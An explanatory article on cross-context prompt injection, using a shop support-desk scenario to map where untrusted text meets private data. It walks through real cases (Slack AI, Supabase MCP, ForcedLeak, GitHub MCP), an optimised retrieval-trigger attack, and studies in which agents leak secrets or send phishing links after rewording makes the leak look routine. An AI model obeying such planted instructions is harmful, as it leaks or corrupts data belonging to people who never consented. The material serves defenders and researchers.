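# Cross-context prompt injection: how one person's text can corrupt or leak another person's data in an LLM system

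## How text from different people ends up in one prompt

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. Companies build applications around LLMs, such as assistants that summarise email or help-desk tools that draft replies. Each time an application calls the model, it assembles a context, which is all the text the model will work from, including instructions, a request, documents and the output of other software. Parts of the context often come from people who have no reason to trust one another. In cross-context prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, and those instructions change how the model handles someone else's data.

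### What the application puts in the context

An LLM by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the application has to supply the whole context each time. The context starts with system instructions, which the company running the application writes in advance to set out the assistant's job and its limits. The user's request follows, usually with the conversation so far. Many business applications then use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and adds the best matches before the model answers. Some models also work as agents, using tools over several steps to do things such as send email or run code. The software runs each tool the model calls and adds the result to the context. The application may also include memory, which is notes saved from earlier sessions.

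An assistant can search much of an organisation's data. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, searched the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Only employees could use the assistant, but anyone could get text into the model's input by emailing an employee.

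The application joins the pieces, and the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that it processes. A chat template, fixed when the model was trained, places special markers around each piece to show its role (system, user or tool). *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents these markers for several model families and reports that they differ completely from one family to the next. In every family, the markers are themselves tokens. The model learns to take account of them in training, but nothing outside the model makes it do so.

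In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a developer can pass a customer's input as a parameter, and the database engine will then never run that input as a command. David C pointed out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that LLMs have no equivalent. The model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C expects that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way parameters prevent SQL injection.

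Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weakly the markers separate one role from another. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations. They then took what users had written in 200 real conversations, put it behind the marker for tool output, and ran the classifier again. In all four models they tried, the classifier still gave the text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's and never more than 20 per cent of being tool output, so the wording outweighed the marker. These models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial ones may do better, but the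 result fits what attackers find in practice, which is that models tend to give a user's authority to text that sounds like a user's request.

### Direct and indirect injection

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he complains that people now also use it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to say what its maker forbids. Prompt injection, in his sense, comes from mixing trusted and untrusted text in one context. It endangers whoever relies on the application, whereas jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the model's maker.

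In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker gets text into the victim's interaction with the model (Microsoft, 2025, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*). For example, when the victim asks for a summary of a web page, the application adds the page to the request. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system and can use a file as ordinary as plain text.

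In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, and a test application they had built, which gave an LLM access to search, web pages, email, an address book and a small memory, all filled with prepared content. Planted text made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results. It also made the chatbot coax a user, played by the researchers, into giving a name, and then offer a link containing that name. In the test application, an email with planted instructions made the assistant forward that email to the user's contacts. Applications like this are now ordinary products, but the paper reported only demonstrations, without success rates, on models that are long obsolete.

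Planted instructions have also turned up on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-facing servers, and confirmed about 15,300 instances on some 11,700 pages. Customer-support agents were among the targets. Most instances were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the total. Many were attempts by site owners to keep AI systems off their content. When the researchers tested 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 per cent, among smaller models reading plain text. That result is mildly reassuring about crude attacks but is little evidence about careful ones, because the search looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and would have missed an attack that reads like normal correspondence.

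### A support desk with four parties

Suppose an online shop runs a support desk. Customers write in through a public web form, and each message becomes a ticket. The staff have an LLM assistant that can search the tickets and read customer records. It can also reply to whoever filed a ticket, without anyone approving the reply, and display links in its answers to staff.

Max files a ticket. It begins as a complaint about a late parcel, and further down it contains instructions meant for the assistant. Ben, an ordinary customer, is waiting for a late parcel too and has filed a ticket of his own. His record holds his home address, phone number and order history. Max has never heard of Ben. Sara, who works at the desk, asks the assistant to go through the open tickets about late deliveries, summarise them and reply where it can. The software finds both tickets, fetches Ben's record in order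 to answer him, and puts everything into one context:

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | Whose data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The shop | The shop's |
| Request | Sara | Nobody's in particular |
| Max's ticket | Max | Max's |
| Ben's ticket | Ben | Ben's |
| Ben's record | The shop's staff and software | Ben's |

Max is the attacker and Sara is the user. The shop is the operator: it runs the application, writes the system instructions and decides which tools the assistant gets. Ben is the data owner, the person whose information is at stake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) distinguish the data owner from the user in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, although descriptions of prompt injection often treat them as one person. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is judged by who sends it, who receives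 it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it may pass. They note that the person it concerns need not be the user. At the support desk, Sara is allowed to read Ben's record and the assistant reads it on her behalf, so no access rule has failed when Max's text and Ben's address end up side by side. Sara may never notice, and Ben isn't there to object.

A model that ignored every instruction in a ticket would miss legitimate requests, because people file tickets to ask for things. "Please confirm the delivery address" is a fair request when Ben makes it about his own parcel. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a line that asks the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. The line is material to report if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user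 told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user authorised and how far the system trusts the source, neither of which can be determined from the sentence alone.

An attack also doesn't have to contain an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email requesting a travel refund that states that the head of department has approved it. The problem is that this claim may be false. Max could likewise write that Ben has asked him to collect the parcel. They argue informally from such cases that any fixed policy will either let some attacks through or block some honest requests. That seems right, but the consequences vary a great deal. A shop whose software never sends one customer's address to another will sometimes frustrate a helpful neighbour, which most shops could accept.

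### Wrong answers and leaked data

Max's ticket can do two kinds of harm. The first is an integrity failure, in which the attacker's text changes an answer or action meant for someone else. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and a line planted in the invoice makes the agent report a total of $50. At the support desk, without leaking any data, Max's text might lead the assistant to list Ben's parcel as delivered, and Sara would then close Ben's complaint.

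A confidentiality failure occurs when the attacker's text causes someone else's data to reach a person not entitled to it. In the invoice case, the planted line would get the agent to send a copy to the attacker. At the support desk, the reply to Max might include Ben's home address. Or the assistant might show Sara a link to a site that Max controls, with Ben's phone number in the web address, and clicking it would send the number to Max's server. The reply and the link are both exfiltration channels, which are any routes by which data in the context can reach the attacker.

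Chang and colleagues review a publicly documented attack that is close to Ben's situation. A user asked a command-line assistant to look up one customer, Johann, in a spreadsheet. Instructions planted in one cell made the model collect details from other customers' rows and write them into its answer as a control code. The model only produced text and called no tool, but the terminal program displaying the answer acted on the code and sent out a network request containing the details.

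An agent can do what the user asked and still leak data. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a report to their supervisor. The agent does so, but an injection makes it send the report to the attacker too. Because the supervisor received the report, the user has no reason to suspect a leak.

Private data can also serve an attacker who never sees it. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a product's seller could write text that a shopper's assistant would read alongside the shopper's private notes and preferences. The seller knew nothing about the shopper. The planted text gave only general directions, in effect to keep the product in view, connect it to whatever the assistant knew of the shopper's needs, and offer help with the next step. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of shoppers who chose the product rose by an average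 of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. The shoppers were also language models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often people would be persuaded. They do show that the planted text shifted the assistant's advice in the seller's favor, which a check for outgoing data would not have detected.

### Other names for the problem

Microsoft's documents use the abbreviation XPIA for indirect prompt injection. A developer page from April 2025 uses the term "cross-domain prompt injection" (Microsoft, 2025). Nakibly (2025), writing for Microsoft in October 2025, expanded the abbreviation as "cross-prompt injection attack", as did Microsoft (2026) in February 2026. Nakibly used it alongside "user prompt injection attack", which means direct injection. Willison found the abbreviation little used outside Microsoft. XPIA is broader than cross-context prompt injection because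 it includes attacks where nobody else's data is in the context, such as a web page that makes a chatbot talk like a pirate.

The term "LLM scope violation" is narrower. Aim Labs, a security research group, introduced it in 2025 when it disclosed EchoLeak, a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (one that needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant). Ravia, who wrote the disclosure, defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Responding to the disclosure, Willison (2025) saw no new pattern and no need for a term, since models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. Willison is right about the mechanism, but Ravia argues that the name has a practical use. "Stack overflow" is only one kind of buffer overflow, a classic programming error,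 but in Ravia's view having a name for it helped engineers build a defence against that kind. The term "LLM scope violation" does give defenders something specific to check, which is whether text from outside has led the model to draw on internal data.

The oldest of the names, "confused deputy", comes from operating systems. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user, who could not write to the billing file directly, named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.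 Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using.

Sara's assistant is a deputy of this kind. It can read Ben's record because the shop allows it to, and it can act on Max's ticket because handling tickets is its job. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a token the user had supplied. This works when a program handles each authority in separate lines of code. An LLM mixes everything it reads, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do. Any reliable record of where data came from has to be kept outside the model, for instance as information-flow labels, which are tags that ordinary software keeps on each piece of data to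 show how far to trust it and who may read it.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the most useful of these names for judging a design quickly. An attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support desk has all three: Ben's record, Max's ticket, and the replies and links. If the shop completely removes any one of them, Max can no longer get Ben's address. Willison warns that people who connect tools from different suppliers can create this combination without noticing, and that a single tool may contain all three parts. The test only covers theft, though. Even with replies and links switched off, Max's ticket could put a false line about Ben's parcel into Sara's summary.

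## Mapping where untrusted text meets private data

Anyone building or approving an assistant like Sara's can list everything that can enter its context and every way it can act or show something, and so find most of the dangerous combinations before anyone tries an attack.

### Sources, owners and exits

A source is anything from which the application can add text to the context, including places the assistant can reach through a tool but rarely does. For each source, the reviewer asks who could have written the text, wherever it is stored now, whose data the source holds, and which account the application uses to read it. That account may be the user's own, a shared service account or an administrator's. People often skip the question about the account, but the account's permissions limit what an attacker's text can make the assistant fetch. If the assistant signs in with an account that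 can open every customer record, Max's ticket can in principle reach all of them.

| Source | Who can write to it | Whose data it holds | Authority used to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The shop's developers | The shop's | The application's own |
| Sara's request | Sara, and the author of anything she pastes in | Depends on the request | Sara's |
| Tickets, with their subject lines and attachments | Anyone who opens the web form | The customer who filed the ticket | Sara's |
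| Customer records | Staff, and customers through the name and address fields | The customer | Sara's |
| Error messages and other tool output | Whoever supplied the text that the tool repeats | Depends on the tool | The application's own |

Customer records such as Ben's can contain untrusted text because the shop's software stores whatever a customer types at the checkout. Max can therefore put a sentence in the name field of his own record.

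The reviewer then lists the exits and notes who can see what passes through each. The support desk's exits are the reply and the link. Any tool that writes to a place an outsider can later read is also an exit, even if its name suggests only storage.

With both lists in hand, the reviewer goes through the assistant's tasks and looks for those that meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta:

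| Task and settings | Outsider's text | Someone else's data within reach | Way out | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise and answer all late-delivery tickets | Max's ticket | Ben's ticket and record | Reply to Max; link shown to Sara | **Yes** |
| Summarise Max's ticket alone, with the same tools | Max's ticket | Every record Sara can open | Reply to Max; link shown to Sara | **Yes** |
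| Summarise all late-delivery tickets, replies off | Max's ticket | Ben's ticket and record | Link shown to Sara | **Yes** |
| Summarise all late-delivery tickets, replies and links off | Max's ticket | Ben's ticket and record | None | No |
| Answer Max, with lookups restricted to Max's own ticket and record | Max's ticket | None | Reply to Max | No |

The easiest combination to overlook is the summary of Max's ticket alone. Sara has asked about one ticket, so Ben's record isn't in the context when the model starts work. But Max's text can get the assistant to use its tool for opening records. The map therefore has to show everything the assistant can fetch, which is usually far more than the task needs. Switching off both replies and links stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful. Restricting the lookup keeps the reply and removes access to Ben's data, provided that ordinary software,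 not the model, picks the record based on the account that filed the ticket.

### Why permission checks miss the problem

Sara is allowed to open both Max's ticket and Ben's record, so reading them together breaks no access rule. Sending Ben's address to Max in the reply breaks none either, because the shop gave the assistant a tool for answering whoever filed a ticket.

Each of those checks concerns one person and one object, so none of them compares the people who will read the reply with the people entitled to read the material the model used to write it. Access control has mostly left that comparison to the judgment of whoever holds the permission. This is reasonable with a human employee like Sara, who would not send Ben's address to Max just because a ticket told her to, but a model can't be relied on to refuse.

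Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, make the same observation about agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Such agents often treat retrieved text as an authoritative part of the task, so an injected instruction can steer them without breaking any access rule. (A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server; "connector" is the plainer word.)

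Narrower permissions help by limiting what an attacker can reach. But they can't separate untrusted text from private data when the job requires both, as answering late-delivery tickets requires tickets and records. Permissions also tend to be too coarse. In the shopping experiments of Wang and colleagues, the seller needed only permission to write its own product's entry. A seller should be able to describe its product without being able to direct the shopper's assistant, but a permission system that controls only who may write the entry can't enforce that distinction.

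### Public and private channels in one search

In Slack, a workplace chat service, only members of a private channel can read it, but anyone with an account in the company's workspace can search public channels. Slack AI searches both kinds to answer a user's questions. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (August 2024) describes an attack that let an account holder steal data from private channels they could not open.

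A developer had saved an API key, a password that one program uses to reach another, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted one message that named the key's service and told the model to put the key in a link's address. When the developer later asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages. Slack AI answered with a fake error notice and a link for logging in again. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server. The attack could work even if the attacker didn't know what the developer had stored and the developer never joined or noticed the public channel.

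The answer cited only the developer's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a variant that showed a user a phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. So the citations in an answer don't reliably show which text shaped it. An operator who wants to trace an attack needs the application's log of what it put in the context.

Slack initially rejected the report, telling PromptArmor on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that it was "intended behavior" for all members of a workspace to be able to search public channels. Slack was right about the permissions, but a permissions review can miss this kind of attack. The attacker's message was properly included in the search results, and the harm came from what the model did with it when a private message was also in its context. PromptArmor published the next day.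 Slack (2024) then announced that it had deployed a patch on the day of publication. It said the problem could let an account holder phish colleagues for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

On 14 August, the day PromptArmor sent its report, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that instructions hidden in a PDF would work the same way if an employee downloaded the file and uploaded it to Slack. The attacker would then no longer need an account. Administrators could turn the feature off, but would know to do so only if they realised that the update let a new group of people write into the context.

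### Customers' text in the company's own database

Supabase provides databases to software developers, and its connector lets a coding assistant query them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes an attack by General Analysis that closely resembles Max's. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket tells the agent to read a table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens. The attack uses no link or email because the agent copies the tokens into a part of the database that the attacker can already read.

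The authority column shows why the loss was so large. The database had row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each account may read, but the connector signed in with a "service role" that is exempt from those rules. A developer who wanted only a list of tickets therefore gave the attacker read access to the whole database.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes the statement that the company's connector "bypasses" row-level security, which it says remained fully enforced, and adds that no customer had reported a leak through the connector. But it also acknowledges that the connector may run with higher privileges and did so here. This largely undercuts the objection, because the rules did not restrict the account in use even though they were in force. Supabase accepts the main point, that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further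 safeguards risks a leak, and attributes the risk to the way LLMs work with tools in general.

The disagreement about the remedy is more useful. Willison pointed out that Supabase's read-only setting stops the agent from leaking data by writing it to the ticket. Pomerium, a company that sells access gateways, also called the write the worst step. Supabase still regards prompt injection as the chief concern when the setting is on, since the agent can be led to output private data that it has read. Both points are right. Read-only mode stops data from leaving through the database, but data may still leave through other tools the developer has connected. Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, and reported that this reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real customers.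 A developer building a prototype can follow that advice, but the support desk can't, because Sara's assistant is there to work on real tickets. Supabase has since begun to host the connector itself, and asks developers to read about the risks before they set it up.

Untrusted text also met private data in Agentforce, a platform for building agents from Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature takes enquiries from a form on a company's public website and stores them among the company's customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, Noma Security found that an attacker could use the form to extract sensitive customer data, and reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Noma named it ForcedLeak, and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

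The attacker needed only to fill in the form. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), its description field accepts about 42,000 characters, enough to fit instructions inside an ordinary enquiry. The instructions stayed in the customer database until an employee had the agent process the enquiry. The agent then gathered other records and sent them out in a web request. A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may contact, should have blocked the request, but one approved domain had expired and an attacker could have registered it.

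Salesforce treated this as a flaw, recovering the domain and starting to enforce a list of trusted web addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Those measures block one way for data to leave, but strangers can still write into lead records, so a company that uses the feature should keep marking those records as untrusted. In August 2025, before the finding became public, Salesforce had also started to require a person's confirmation for a range of standard Agentforce actions, citing prompt injection. Its *Security Advisories* list includes adding a comment to a customer's case, cancelling an order and resetting a password. A map should record both actions that can leak data, such as adding a comment, and actions that do harm without a leak, such as cancelling an order.

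In January 2026, data leaked through an approved domain that had not lapsed and that Google still controlled. Willison reports that when a user of Superhuman AI, an email assistant, asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's policy allowed images from Google's document domain, and a form on that domain will save data that arrives in an image request. Superhuman fixed the problem promptly. Because anyone can create a form on that domain, an inventory of exits has to record who can receive data at an address as well as who owns it.

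### Public and private code repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, but only people the owner admits can access a private one. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that GitHub's connector gives an agent access to both kinds because it works through the user's account.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. The researchers filed an issue containing instructions on the public repository. Then, acting as the user, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone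 could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow". The company showed one successful attack and gave no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't establish how reliably the attack worked.

Invariant Labs said the connector's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server alone. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. Once the agent has read an issue on the public repository, the software refuses any call that names a private one. This keeps untrusted public text and private data out of the same session, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

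In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began to scan the connector's tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, and to block any call that contains them unless the user overrides the block. GitHub said this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have let Invariant Labs' pull request through, because a salary and a plan to emigrate are not secrets in that sense. In December, GitHub (2025) started to strip hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, which does not remove visible instructions. It also added an optional lockdown mode, in which the connector withholds public-repository content written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code.

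Lockdown mode comes closest to addressing the cause, because it keeps the outsider's text away from the model. But it also prevents the agent from sorting strangers' bug reports, which is a large part of its job in many public projects.

The mode also had a bug that shows why the map should cover whose authority the defences use. The connector decides whose text to admit by checking on GitHub who may change a given repository. In a setup with several users, it kept using the first user's credentials for this check, even when someone else was using it. If the two users had different access to a repository, the filter could wrongly pass an outsider's text to the model, according to Docker's *CVE 2026 48529*. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected and rates the severity as medium.

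In July 2026, more than a year after Invariant Labs' demonstration, Noma Security demonstrated a similar attack, according to The Hacker News' *Data Leak*. Noma made GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on repositories, leak the contents of an organisation's private repositories. The attacker only had to open a normal-looking issue on a public one. GitHub describes lockdown mode as a protection against this kind of issue. But the attack also depended on the organisation having given the agent read access across its repositories. That access belongs in the authority column, and the organisation can change it without waiting for a new filter.

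### Mistakes that make a map wrong

A common error is to mark a source as trusted because it is internal. The ForcedLeak instructions were in the company's own customer database, and the Slack message came from an account inside the company's workspace. Where text is stored shows who can read it but little about who wrote it. For each field, a reviewer should ask who could have supplied the text, and treat the field as untrusted if nobody knows. If the assistant summarizes Max's ticket in an internal note, the summary is still partly Max's text.

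Reviewers also tend to list documents but forget the other text that comes with them. GitHub had to remove invisible characters, hidden HTML attributes and text inside code blocks that the page does not display. A person reading an issue on the screen will see none of this, so reviewers have to check the text that the application passes to the model. Felendler and colleagues go further and assume that an attacker may control tool descriptions, tool output and error messages. This can apply even to a shop that wrote its own tools. If Max types a sentence in place of an order number, and the lookup fails with an error message that repeats it, the shop's own software has passed his sentence to the model.

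Finally, the map may be out of date because users have since added a connector, which may complete the trifecta, as Willison warned. If the shop turns off replies and links and Sara then connects her own email account to the assistant, the assistant can send data out again, though the shop believes it can't.

Software that a user installs for another purpose can also expose private data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by Manifold Security that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but did not check that a person had made the click. Any other browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. The forged click is not prompt injection,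 but it lets an outsider's software use the assistant's authority, and an inventory limited to the operator's own components would omit the extension.

The reviewer should therefore work from the connectors and extensions active on users' accounts, and repeat the mapping when these change. Having fewer of them helps. GitHub's connector now lets an operator switch on individual tools, so someone who needs only to read files and pull requests can enable two tools instead of the 27 in the groups that contain them. GitHub presented this mainly as a way to save context space, but each tool left out is also one less source or exit to check.

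## How an attacker's text gets retrieved and obeyed

Max's ticket can affect Ben only if the application puts the ticket into the context and the model then acts on the instructions in it. The attack's chance of success is the chance that the ticket enters the context, multiplied by the chance that the model obeys it once it is there. A defender can reduce either one. Separating them also helps in interpreting test results, because many tests place the attacker's text straight into the context and so measure only how often the model obeys it.

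Sometimes the first condition is easy to meet. If the shop's software selects tickets by category, Max only has to choose "late delivery" on the web form. If a user asks for a summary of a particular email, that email is certain to be in the context. Max has a harder job when the software searches a large store and keeps only a few results, as RAG systems do, because his text must then rank above most of the legitimate documents.

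### How a search by meaning picks documents

RAG systems commonly rank documents with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a passage into a long list of numbers called a vector. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The search has four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software runs every document through the embedding model and stores the vectors.
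2. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector with the same model.
3. It compares the question's vector *q* with each stored vector *d*, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product *q · d* divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction.
4. It adds the text of the *K* highest-scoring documents to the context, where *K* is a small fixed number such as five.

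If Sara asks which customers are waiting for a late parcel, Ben's complaint scores well because it is about one, but a ticket that contains only instructions to an AI system scores badly. To be retrieved, Max's ticket has to score higher than the document that would otherwise have come fifth. None of the four steps depends on who wrote a document.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed that text in a planted document could corrupt the answers Copilot for Microsoft 365 gave other employees, and that a cache used during retrieval could leak confidential data. They called their work ConfusedPilot, after Hardy's confused deputy.

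### Making planted text rank high

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often a search over many honest documents returns a planted one. They used 11 public collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. When they planted attack text unaltered, it never appeared in the top five results.

They then put a short string, the "trigger fragment", in front of the instructions. It serves only to make the planted text more similar to one question that the attacker expects a user to ask. To build it, the attacker only needs to be able to send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, a service that OpenAI and others sell. The attacker doesn't need to see the other documents or the model's internals.

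The attack uses the cross-entropy method, a standard optimisation technique. It starts with every token equally likely in each of ten positions. It draws 5,000 random strings, attaches each to the instructions, and scores the result against the question. It then keeps the best fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next draw, and repeats this 30 times. Producing one trigger cost $0.21 with OpenAI's small embedding model.

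For each collection, the researchers took 100 questions and planted one document per question. On seven of the 11 collections, triggers of five to ten tokens put the planted document in the top five results almost every time. MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (arguments) were harder, with a rate typically above 80 per cent using about 15 tokens. The paper's summary reports "near-100% retrieval" on all 11, which is a slight overstatement.

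The attack worked less often when the honest documents already matched the question well, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best honest document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack worked and 0.82 when it failed. At the support desk, Max would therefore find it harder to get text into the results for a question that dozens of tickets answer well than for an unusual one.

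The attacker also has to guess the question and the embedding model. Each trigger is tuned to one question, but this is a weak protection. Rewording the questions lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10 per cent on most collections, and tuning against several rewordings at once restored it. A bad guess about the embedding model can lower the rate much more. Triggers built with the smallest Qwen3 embedding model got into the top five results only 10 per cent of the time when the target used OpenAI's, although triggers built with OpenAI's model averaged 74 per cent across the models tested. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested only embedding-based searches. Some systems also match keywords or use a second model to re-rank the results, and either might weaken the attack.

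### From retrieval to action

The same researchers tested whole attacks on an assistant that searched one person's mailbox in the Enron archive, a public collection of real company emails. The assistant could also send messages, list contacts and run Python code. The researchers had a model write ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask, and planted one malicious email for each. In the version shown here, the planted email began with the trigger, then gave the owner's question, then the instructions.

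| Attacker's goal | Agents | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a fixed answer | One | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | One | 84% | 74% |
| Make that email carry the instructions onward | One | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | One | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals the user's login keys | One | 2% | 22% |
| Run code that steals the user's login keys | Several | 80% | 36% |

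The search returned the planted email at least 98 per cent of the time in every row, so the differences come almost entirely from how often the model obeyed the email. GPT-4o usually refused instructions involving openly harmful code but readily followed instructions to do routine email work, including the attacker's.

The paper's headline figure, the 80 per cent in the last row, is for a system in which one agent gives tasks to others. With a single agent, GPT-4o ran the code only 2 per cent of the time. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code receives it from another agent, without the email or the user's request, and so has little to indicate that the code is malicious. That is plausible, but they had also adapted the instructions to the multi-agent system, so the number of agents may not explain the whole increase. The figures are also rough, because they come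 from ten questions and five repeats.

A simpler attack puts only the user's question in front of the instructions. When the goal was to have GPT-4o send a phishing link, the search returned this version 56 per cent of the time, and the attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Replacing the question with the trigger raised retrieval to 100 per cent and success to 66 per cent. The agent obeyed about two-thirds of the retrieved emails in both cases, so better retrieval accounts for nearly all of the gain. Using the trigger and the question together raised success to 84 per cent, which suggests that the text around an instruction can also affect obedience.

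### When the model obeys

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) leaves out retrieval and studies only whether an agent obeys injected text. The experiment gave an agent a made-up secret token, a rule that the token could go only to one trusted server, and a web page to summarise. The agent then took a single action. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page contained the attack.

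They first tested ten classes of injection, including blunt commands, text hidden in the page's code, fake search results, encoded instructions and messages posing as an IT audit. With 20 trials per class, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, leaked the token in 19.5 per cent of trials and GPT-4o mini in 10.0 per cent, while GPT-4o never leaked it. All of GPT-4o mini's leaks came from one class, which succeeded in all 20 trials. In that class, the page presented the leak as a question of where to route data rather than arguing for disclosure.

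Rahman and Kim then rewrote this class in seven ways. Some pages made the token look like an ordinary part of the job, such as a checksum to add to the summary or a value in a configuration block. Others named a server whose address resembled the trusted one. A successful attack still sent the token to the attacker, but GPT-4o now leaked it in every trial with two of the seven versions and in 70 per cent of trials with another.

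Rahman and Kim deleted the confidentiality rule to test whether the new wording worked by overcoming a refusal. GPT-4o's leak rate on the rewritten pages went from 31.9 to 38.1 per cent, a smaller difference than they saw between two runs of the same test, and the original ten classes still extracted nothing. So the rule had very little effect. They conclude that the model ignored a plain request for the secret because it looked out of place, and followed the rewritten one because it looked like part of the task. Ye and colleagues likewise found that a model judges whose text it is reading more by the wording than by the markers around it.

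It also matters whether the application gives the model a page as plain text or as HTML. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, 13 models followed injections found on the web in 3.9 per cent of trials with plain text and 1.1 per cent with HTML. The markup often shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. But in a fifth of the HTML trials, the page was too long for the model to handle. A developer who wants plain text would do better to delete the hidden elements before converting. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output doesn't show that the attack failed.

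### Three wordings and 96 per cent

Rahman and Kim also tested how much the attack's success depends on its exact wording by writing five paraphrases of the checksum version and running each ten times on GPT-4o. The success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a mean of 52. Based on these rates, they report that an attacker who tries three wordings succeeds about 96 per cent of the time.

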